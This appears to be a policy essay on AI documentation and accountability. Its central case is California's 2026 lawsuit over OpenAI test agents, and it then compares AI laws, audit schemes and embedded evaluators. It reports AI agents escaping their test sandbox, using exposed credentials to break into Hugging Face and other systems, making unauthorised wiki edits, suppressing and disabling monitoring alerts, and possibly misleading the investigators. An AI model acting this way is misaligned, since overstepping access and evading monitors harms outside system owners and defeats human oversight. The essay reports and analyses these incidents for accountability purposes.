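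According to California's complaint, as summarised in Arntz's *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks working full-time on repairs. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI wrote that the events did not affect "OpenAI customer data", which is compatible with Hugging Face's account but easy to misread as meaning that no customer data was affected.

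The table combines OpenAI's account with two others. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) covers the June alert. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August.

| Date in 2026 | Warning or discovery | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or what it meant |
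| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–8 July | The agents overloaded a shared service and caused an outage | Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, then testing resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by autonomous agents | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, unaware that its own agents were responsible |
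| 19 July | An OpenAI alert flagged unusual activity on its own systems | Staff began stopping the tests and investigating |
| 20 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that it already had, because of the attack | OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same |

OpenAI (2026) initially gave a more flattering impression, writing in its post of 21 July that its "security team discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the break-in on OpenAI's own systems, but Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack on its side. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Reuters had earlier reported much the same. According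 to CTech, OpenAI said that the Reuters report contained inaccuracies but did not specify them.

An investigator can compare OpenAI's July and August accounts because both are public and dated. The August account is far more damaging. OpenAI wrote there that it had tools for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". It added that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

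Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). That period covers the attack but not the sighting in May, the alert in June or the discovery on 19 and 20 July. The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI for information about whether it should have acted sooner.

### How the officials got started

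The first officials to act were the attorneys general of 15 states, not including California, who wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August. Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), relies on public statements about the attack, namely OpenAI's July post, Hugging Face's technical timeline and news reports. It cites no model documentation, such as a system card or safety framework.

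In the letter, the officials told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records and warned that a court could penalise it if it did not. Several categories repeat the company's own words. For example, OpenAI had written that the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", so the officials asked it to keep all its material on any test of that description. It would have been hard for OpenAI to claim that it did not know which tests they meant. On 21 August Alabama went further and announced a subpoena to find out whether the company had broken the state's consumer-protection laws (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)).

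Bonta announced California's formal investigation in September, although he said his office had been involved from the start. In 2025, he had cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring after the company signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, he was also watching the industry's compliance with laws on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights.

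The agreement gave Bonta good questions to ask, such as whether the committee had reviewed Internal Model 1 before the tests began. But he didn't need the agreement or SB 53 to demand documents, because California's Government Code already lets the Attorney General subpoena records for an investigation before deciding whether to sue. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September.

By then he had reason to think that OpenAI's public account was incomplete. Early that month, outside researchers published evidence that its agents had made more than 15,000 edits since mid-May to DseWiki, a German-language wiki about programming. OpenAI had known for weeks. It said it had kept quiet because it considered the episode a type of "misalignment" that it had already disclosed. Misalignment here means that a model acted against its developers' intentions. Within days, researchers had linked the agents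 to 12 more websites, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI argued that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such events. The argument had some merit, because SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out many break-ins, and people wouldn't expect to find news of one in a system card. On 16 September the company published a voluntary standard, along with six reports on worrying behaviour from the previous six months (OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*).

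### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, alleging that the company had told the Attorney General's office it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) gives the number disclosed as 28.

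If the figures are right, there were more than 50 incidents that the company had not made public, though it may have told the owners of some affected systems. The totals don't show how serious those incidents were. "Lost control" could describe an agent that opened a web page it was not supposed to visit, or one that broke into a hospital's records. The state does allege some serious cases, including unauthorised access to foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information, and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

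The totals also do not prove that OpenAI's earlier statements were false. On 28 July the company wrote that it had found no other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face attack. That could be true even if it had 80 lesser incidents on file. It also mentioned "a small number of cases" in which models had used exposed login details, but that is only one way of losing control. To decide whether either statement misled people, an investigator would need a list showing what happened in each incident, when OpenAI learned of it and whether the company told the owner of the affected system.

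The state says it could not get that list. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents the company knew of. According to the state, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents in general terms.

If that is accurate, the Attorney General of OpenAI's home state had by then learned little more from a subpoena about most of these incidents than a newspaper could find online. The exception was the total, which is valuable because no published document contained it. But the complaint gives only the state's side. Bonta sued 47 days after serving the September subpoena, so a judge might want to know what deadlines he had set and whether OpenAI was still collecting records.

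OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so. He also pointed to OpenAI's technical report, the independent analysis, stronger safeguards and the new reporting framework (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing (Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*).

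In the remarks Boone quotes, Pusateri did not dispute the figure of 80. His point about other laboratories has some merit, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during tests. It could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it doesn't address the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI said about its own tests.

### The laws California is using

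The complaint cites two laws on its first page. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public officials act against a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares.

The state does not name SB 53 there. It seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, whereas SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state could still use a breach of SB 53 to prove unfair competition, because a practice counts as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute.

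SB 53 is poorly suited to this case. The attack killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own rules by failing to set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). But OpenAI has named a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its framework under SB 53. SB 53 also has a good-faith exception, whereas under the Unfair Competition Law the state has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anybody relied on what it said.

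The possible penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each defendant, the maximum would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, which is less than the maximum penalty for one violation under SB 53. If the court counted every California customer who received a misleading statement, 100,000 customers would bring the maximum to $500 million. California is also seeking any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations and a court order requiring safer testing.

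The nuisance claim is less conventional. The state argues that unsafe testing stops the public from using computers and networks safely, and that other people should not have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments. At a press conference, Bonta compared AI models to cars and toys, which companies may not build or test without proper safeguards (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). In Hawaii, OpenAI answered Tamlyn Hunt by arguing that nuisance law does not cover abstract harm. That argument is weaker here because Hugging Face spent two weeks on repairs. Still, an attack on one company does not obviously interfere with a right that the whole community shares, which is probably why the state relies so heavily on the other incidents.

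Documents can also matter in a nuisance case, as evidence of what a company knew. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. OpenAI's published warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which the state says go back nearly a decade, could help show that it knew of the danger. OpenAI might argue in its defence that it knew its models were dangerous but reasonably believed the test environment would contain them.

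### How a safety statement becomes evidence of deception

The state can use a safety statement as evidence of deception only if the statement is definite enough to be false, there is evidence of what was actually happening when the company made it, and there is reason to think the difference between the two would mislead people. A boast such as "safety is central to our work" is usually too vague to meet the first condition.

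California objects to two assurances in particular. The first is that OpenAI tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. As Arntz summarises the complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI promised continuous monitoring but did not monitor its models' reasoning live in the relevant environments. OpenAI's August report is strong evidence that this live monitoring was missing. The company can reply that it never promised to monitor reasoning in every test, and that other tools were running, including the one that raised the alert on 27 June. The dispute would then be about what an ordinary reader understands by "continuous".

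The second assurance is that OpenAI tested its models in sandboxes, or isolated computer environments, that were strong enough to hold them. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, and the agents escaped through flaws unknown at the time. That could be a good defence of anything it said in the spring. It's less convincing for July, because staff had already dealt with one escape by then, and the agents were back online the same day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service. The state will need to find out when OpenAI gave each assurance and who at the company knew about the earlier escape at that point.

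OpenAI can cite the GPT-5.6 system card to show that it told the public about agents misusing the internet, but the state can cite the same disclosure to show that OpenAI knew its controls were failing while it continued to promise oversight.

### Whether lawsuits will lead companies to write less

Much of the state's case comes from OpenAI's own reports. Besides the August account, Bonta cites a disclosure from early October that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a later research report in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI published both while Bonta was investigating it, though a more cautious company might have withheld them.

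Nonprofits including Public Citizen gave companies a further reason for caution on 12 November, when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The suit also uses California's laws on unfair business practices, and the nonprofits want a court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they rely on company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

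Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised more safety than it delivered, whereas the nonprofits treat the companies' frank warnings as proof that they know the danger and carry on regardless. If the nonprofits' argument succeeded, an executive could reduce the company's legal risk by not discussing the danger. Unlike Bonta, private parties such as the nonprofits can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test with the money it spends countering a practice that threatens its mission, but the nonprofits would still have to show such costs for each company they are suing.

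The California case should have a more mixed effect on what companies write. The safest response is to make definite promises about monitoring only for systems that someone has checked, which would be an improvement, or to stop making them altogether. Without definite promises, the next case would be harder to bring, as the Midas Project's complaint about missing risk tiers would have been.

Companies have less to gain by hiding incidents when outsiders can discover them. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and outside researchers found the wiki edits. Silence in such cases only gives the state another ground for complaint, as OpenAI found with the 27 disclosures. California's evidence rules also help a little by stopping plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove that a company was at fault. OpenAI can therefore strengthen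 its sandboxes without conceding that the old ones were negligent, though the rule does not stop plaintiffs from using its earlier promises.

### The case measured against the four uses of a record

The table separates the documentation that AI laws require from everything else that officials had to work with.

| Use | Required documentation | Other records |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to open a case | Almost no help: a clue in the GPT-5.6 system card, and no public report on the model mainly responsible | Decisive: Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's post of 21 July |
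| Directing questions | No visible help: the 15 attorneys general cited none of it | Very useful: OpenAI's post identified the test, one of the models and the missing safeguards |
| Testing a claim | Little help: the missing monitoring came to light elsewhere | Useful: OpenAI's August report on its monitors, and the total of more than 80 incidents that it gave the state |
| Holding the firm to a statement or duty | Untested: the state is not seeking SB 53's penalties | Promising but undecided: public assurances and the Preparedness Framework, enforced through consumer law |

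The required documentation did badly partly because SB 53 does not require a public report on powerful models used only in-house. Such a report would have given officials something to read about Internal Model 1. It might not have prevented the attack or revealed the missed warnings, since OpenAI's own incident leaders did not know about the sighting in May.

California may still obtain the full list of incidents, because it can now demand documents as a party to a lawsuit and ask the judge to enforce the demand. The owners of the affected systems have the most immediate use for that list, since some of them may not know that an OpenAI agent was in their systems.

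## Whether the records are self-assessment under another name

The documents that AI laws require played almost no part in California's case against OpenAI. Critics of those laws would have predicted as much, because in their view a firm that judges itself does not become accountable by writing the judgement down. Their argument has five premises:

1. The developer chooses which risks to assess.
2. The developer decides how serious a risk must be before it acts.
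3. The developer chooses the tests and runs them.
4. The developer grades the results and writes the report.
5. Nobody else has to check the report.

The critics conclude that the law produces good evidence that a developer followed a procedure, and little evidence that its model is safe.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this as companies "grading their own homework" and notes that the approach has a poor history in many industries. OpenAI accepts part of this criticism in *Strengthening safety with external testing*, which describes outside assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation".

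### Which premises hold

| Question | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the risks? | The legislature, in a short list of catastrophic risks | The Code names four, and developers must look for others |
| Who sets the thresholds? | The developer | The developer, who must justify them to the AI Office |
| Who chooses and runs the tests? | The developer | The developer, plus outside evaluators unless an exception applies |
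| Who grades the results and writes the report? | The developer | The developer |
| Who must check the report? | Nobody | Nobody, though the AI Office receives it and can test the model |

Developers don't choose the risks in either place. SB 53 leaves out suicide and discrimination because legislators wrote a narrow definition. But developers do have some say over which models they assess. Under its framework, OpenAI applies its process to models it has released and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally.

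The charge of self-assessment fits California well. SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but doesn't require it to use any. In the EU, signatories to the Code must have qualified outsiders test a model with systemic risk, though they choose the outsiders themselves. They are exempt if the model is as safe as one that has already gone through the process or if they can't find a suitable evaluator.

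The two laws also differ in what a developer must do about a danger. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that SB 53 imposes no such duty, even when a company finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model that people are already using. The company would have to do whatever its own framework requires in that situation, which might be very little.

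Even if the records are self-assessments, dismissing them all goes too far, because a self-assessment is better evidence of danger than of safety. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI rated its coming model, Astra, critical for cyber risk and paused some internal work on it until it had stronger security. A company has little reason to invent a result that delays its own product, although a frightening result can also advertise how powerful the product is. An investigator can therefore usually rely on a developer's findings that its model is dangerous, but should look for outside support for claims that it is safe.

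### Research on paper compliance

The worry that firms can satisfy a law with paperwork is older than AI. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s. The laws banned discrimination but did not say clearly what employers had to do, so employers set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers came to treat these as compliance, and in time judges did too. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues analysed 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges had become more likely to infer from the presence of such structures that an employer did not discriminate, without asking whether the structures worked.

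AI safety documents have followed the first part of Edelman's pattern. OpenAI's framework draws on a format first proposed by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. California then made such frameworks compulsory without specifying which standards or methods they must contain (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). OpenAI now uses a single framework to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. The pattern would be complete if a court treated the existence of a framework as proof that a developer had taken care. No court is known to have done so yet, but developers could cite SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith to ask for such a ruling.

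Other research on employers is more encouraging. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly followed 708 private workplaces over three decades. They found that diversity training did little to bring more women and Black people into management, but making a particular person or committee responsible for the result did more. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a framework that names someone who can stop a release.

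In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec explains why firms might prefer an ineffective compliance programme. American law often treats a company more leniently if it has a programme, but courts and regulators have trouble telling a real one from an imitation. A company can therefore buy the cheapest one that looks convincing. Society then bears both the harm from the misconduct that the programme fails to prevent and the expense of the programme itself.

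Krawiec's argument depends on outsiders being unable to tell real compliance from compliance for show, and how well they can tell varies from one AI document to another. Anyone who reads OpenAI's system cards can see that they omit the company's own risk tiers, but almost nobody outside a company can check whether its monitoring software was running on a particular day.

Record-keeping can also alter the work it documents. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), who call this "accountability capture", surveyed 100 practitioners. They found tension between the records organisations want for themselves and those outsiders demand, as well as employee resistance to the new practices. A safety researcher who expects a written concern to end up in court might raise it in conversation instead. The official file would then show fewer concerns even as staff grew more worried. Because the survey relies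 on practitioners' own accounts, it can show that such problems occur but not how much evidence investigators lose as a result.

### The UK's investigation of Snap

A British case shows what can happen when a regulator does read a self-assessment. In February 2023 Snap added My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to Snapchat for paying subscribers, and in April it opened the chatbot to all users. Data protection law required Snap to assess the privacy risks before launch. Snap had written an assessment, but in October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, provisionally found it inadequate, particularly on the risks to children aged 13 to 17. The regulator warned that it might order Snap to stop using people's data for My AI in the UK.

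Snap revised the assessment, and in May 2024 the regulator closed the case without a fine or an order. It said Snap had reviewed the risks more thoroughly and shown that it had put suitable protections in place. The regulator also called the investigation a "warning shot" for the industry.

On a favourable reading, the duty to write an assessment let officials act without proving that My AI had harmed a child. They needed to show only that Snap had not properly considered whether it might, and the threat to suspend the product made Snap do so.

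A sceptic could say that the case only replaced a poor document with a better one. Millions of people kept using the chatbot during the case, and Snap paid no penalty for launching it based on an assessment that the regulator thought inadequate. The regulator's approval covered only data protection, which is just one of a parent's likely worries. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission referred a complaint about My AI to the Justice Department, citing alleged risks and harms to young users.

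The favourable reading is right about the method, because the regulator judged a company's assessment and told the company it wasn't good enough, which SB 53 requires nobody to do. The sceptical reading is stronger on the result. Settling the matter would require knowing which features Snap changed in My AI because of the revised assessment, and whether children were safer afterwards.

### The case for "trust but verify"

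Defenders of SB 53 don't deny that developers assess themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment, presents this as a deliberate choice. Lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check what they say.

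The approach comes from the 2025 California report by Bommasani and colleagues, which drew on the history of consumer products and energy to recommend independent verification of safety claims as well as disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes the same report against SB 53. The report states that "transparency alone is insufficient" because tobacco companies misled the public despite the available evidence.

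Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a good first step but argues that it relies on trusting developers and leaves out most of the verification. With no systematic checks, enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, so the state will probably catch only flagrant violations. Ziosi and colleagues partly agree, writing that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The disagreement is mostly about whether a law with those gaps is worth having in the meantime, and its defenders can give four reasons that it is.

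One argument is that a published promise becomes binding. This is true in law, but no regulator has publicly enforced a promise under SB 53. The Midas Project has twice alleged a breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The company would also have to publish a justification, and the new policy would not excuse a breach of the old one, but nothing in SB 53 makes a weaker policy unlawful.

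There is better evidence that officials can punish false statements. The Federal Trade Commission did so over Workado's accuracy claim, and Texas obtained a settlement from Pieces Technologies. But both relied on ordinary consumer law, as California mainly does against OpenAI. AI laws give officials more statements to check, but officials have so far used older laws to punish false ones.

A further reply is that people behave differently when they have to write down what they are doing. Some good evidence for this comes from pollution laws in several American states, which required factories to draw up plans for reducing toxic chemicals but not to carry out the plans. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) compared about 31,000 plants and found that those subject to such laws cut their toxic releases more than others did. The effect lasted up to six years after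 a state adopted its law.

That result is a reason not to dismiss planning as mere paperwork. But the factories also had to report their emissions in pounds every year, so neighbours and officials could see whether the plans had worked. AI developers publish nothing comparable about the dangers SB 53 covers. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 suggests the opposite of the factory result, since its public promise of oversight did not ensure that its monitors were running.

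Defenders also argue that lawmakers learn from early records what to require next. Illinois built on California's law by adding audits. But the lessons of 2026 came mainly from incidents. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing in September, he cited concerns raised by recent incidents, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Experience with records can also lead officials to require less, as it did with the US rule on source attributes.

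### How banks document their models

American banks have worked under a stricter version of this arrangement for years. They use models to price loans, predict losses and estimate their capital needs, and the staff who build a model have reasons to like its results. In 2011 two federal regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, told banks in guidance known as SR 11-7 to have each model validated by people who did not build it and had enough standing to challenge those who did. The builders had to document the model well enough for somebody unfamiliar with it to understand its workings, limitations and assumptions.

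The validators examine the theory behind the model, watch how it performs in use and compare its predictions with what later happened. Bank examiners, who can read the internal files, then judge whether the bank is doing this properly.

In April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with more flexible guidance. The new guidance keeps the idea of independent challenge, but it is non-binding and aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative AI, so AI developers can use it only as an example to copy.

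The design is useful because of who reads the documentation. A bank's modellers have less reason to hide a weakness than a developer writing a system card, because their file is confidential and they write it for a colleague whose job is to find fault. The developer is writing for customers, investors, journalists and possible opponents in court. The EU's technical documentation comes closest to the banks' arrangement, but no official has to read it unless the AI Office requests it.

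Independent validators can fail too. In January 2012 reviewers at JPMorgan Chase approved a new model that cut the reported risk of one trading portfolio by about half. The bank later lost more than $6 billion on that portfolio. Its own investigation found that the review had not been rigorous enough, and that a spreadsheet formula divided by the sum of two numbers where the modeller had intended their average.

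Borrowers default every month, so a bank's validator can also soon tell whether a model's predictions were accurate. No reform can give AI developers this advantage. A validator may never be able to check a developer's estimate that its model is unlikely to help cause a catastrophe against outcomes, and has to examine the method instead.

### Compulsory audits and who pays for them

Outside audits are the most direct answer to the complaint that nobody has to check the records. California and New York don't require them of AI developers, but Illinois will from January 2028. According to Levi and colleagues, the auditor must assess the developer's compliance and internal controls, explain each departure from the law and recommend improvements. The developer must send the auditor's report to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI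 regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from transparency to verification.

The audits move the records only partly away from self-assessment. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that they confirm whether companies comply with their own standards. An auditor could catch a developer that promised to monitor every test and didn't, but a developer could pass every year if it had promised only to "consider" monitoring, and such wording is common.

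Other states will benefit from the audits Illinois requires without passing a law of their own. A California official, for example, will be able to read them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' similar laws amount to a national standard, because developers release the same models everywhere.

California has passed two laws on who may audit AI, but SB 53 still doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 provides for the state to certify, by January 2028, independent organisations that can test AI models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from doing the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software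 Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing.

Choosing and paying the auditor is the hardest problem. Even under Illinois's rules on financial independence, an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

An experiment in India suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked matters a great deal. Factories in the state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund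 and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then cut their pollution.

Illinois has adopted none of these three changes for AI, though it could copy the first two fairly easily. The state can already charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of administering the law, so it has a model for a central fund. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because an auditor who inspects a company's controls may not produce a single number that someone else can check.

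Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. These rules would be awkward in such a small field. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led California's 2025 report and helped write Carnegie's 2026 study, now works at Anthropic. Another of the study's writers works at the California office that receives developers' reports. Many of the people behind *Frontier AI Auditing* belong to organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have experience of auditing but also stand to benefit from more of it.

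They propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an audit proves. At the lowest level, the auditor examines a particular system within a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. The second level requires more access to internal information and covers the whole organisation. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They describe the lowest level as the best of current practice and consider the top two not yet feasible. An Illinois audit report that stated its level would be much easier to interpret than one that found "substantial compliance".

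Some auditors may not be able to afford an independent investigation. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it used GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than 70,000 messages between agents. This used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided for free. The Next Web pointed out that one company had therefore supplied the tool, the subject and the funding. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Public money would remove OpenAI as the funder. Using a rival's model, or checking Sol's work with a second model, would reduce the conflict of having Sol investigate an attack it took part in.

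### The evaluators inside OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Ten days later OpenAI published seven principles that it wants outside assessors to follow, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the four organisations it appointed in November.

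| Evaluator | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, unpaid; no published results on internal-only models |
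| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

These arrangements give evaluators much more than a few days with a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. The new evaluators can examine models during training, and Transluce can read the models' raw written reasoning. The evaluators also grade the results themselves, which directly answers one premise of the self-assessment charge.

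OpenAI keeps control of much else in the pilot. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides whether to grant requests for more access and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes to that committee.

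The rule on internal models is the most serious limit. If Transluce found a problem in a model like the unreleased one that did most of the damage to Hugging Face, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Apollo's terms have a different weakness. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The other terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), are more favourable. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unflattering, and Apollo may say when the company has refused to confirm something. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats this right to explain its limits as essential. An investigator should first read the part of the reports that explains those limits, because a list of refusals shows where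 to direct a subpoena.

Critics say the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages, and staff can't speak freely to Apollo unless OpenAI has approved them in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and it expects to deepen the relationships. By early December Apollo was also saying that the limits were too narrow for a credible assessment. Its head of research said OpenAI treated the task as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

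Apollo's willingness to complain in public is a good sign of its independence. But OpenAI chose the evaluators and the scope, and no law stops it from ending the programme. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Nothing in the reported terms obliges OpenAI to delay a model because an evaluator objects.

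### Fixed requirements and their cost

Auditing a developer against a vague promise achieves little, so some reformers want the law to specify what developers must do. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let a federal agency set and update minimum safety measures based on the best of what companies already do. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned releases posing an unreasonable risk of severe harm, but the final law follows California's approach.

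OpenAI has asked for fixed requirements too. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, it called on California to strengthen the law. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards throughout development. A monitoring duty would address the failure OpenAI had just admitted. An official could also check compliance by asking a yes-or-no question about a particular test, which is rarely possible with a framework. But neither change would by itself bring in an outsider to check compliance.

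Fixed requirements can go out of date or measure the wrong thing. If the law named a particular test for hacking ability, developers could train their models to do well on it, and within a year all models might pass or all might fail. Requirements about conduct, such as keeping logs, running monitors and naming the version tested, should last longer than requirements about scores.

They also cost money. OpenAI said that its improvements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" protecting large firms from smaller rivals, though he added that the protections might still be necessary. When OpenAI opposed state rules in 2025, it similarly wrote that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

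For now, the revenue threshold largely answers this objection. Illinois requires audits only of frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. For a company just over that line, an investigation on the scale of METR's would use credits worth 0.08% of its annual revenue, and staff time would add to the cost. A threshold based only on computing power would be much harder on a young company that had raised enough money to train one large model but had few sales. If legislators extend the duties to such firms, requiring them to record a short list of facts would burden them less than requiring an annual audit.

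### Random inspections and whistleblowers

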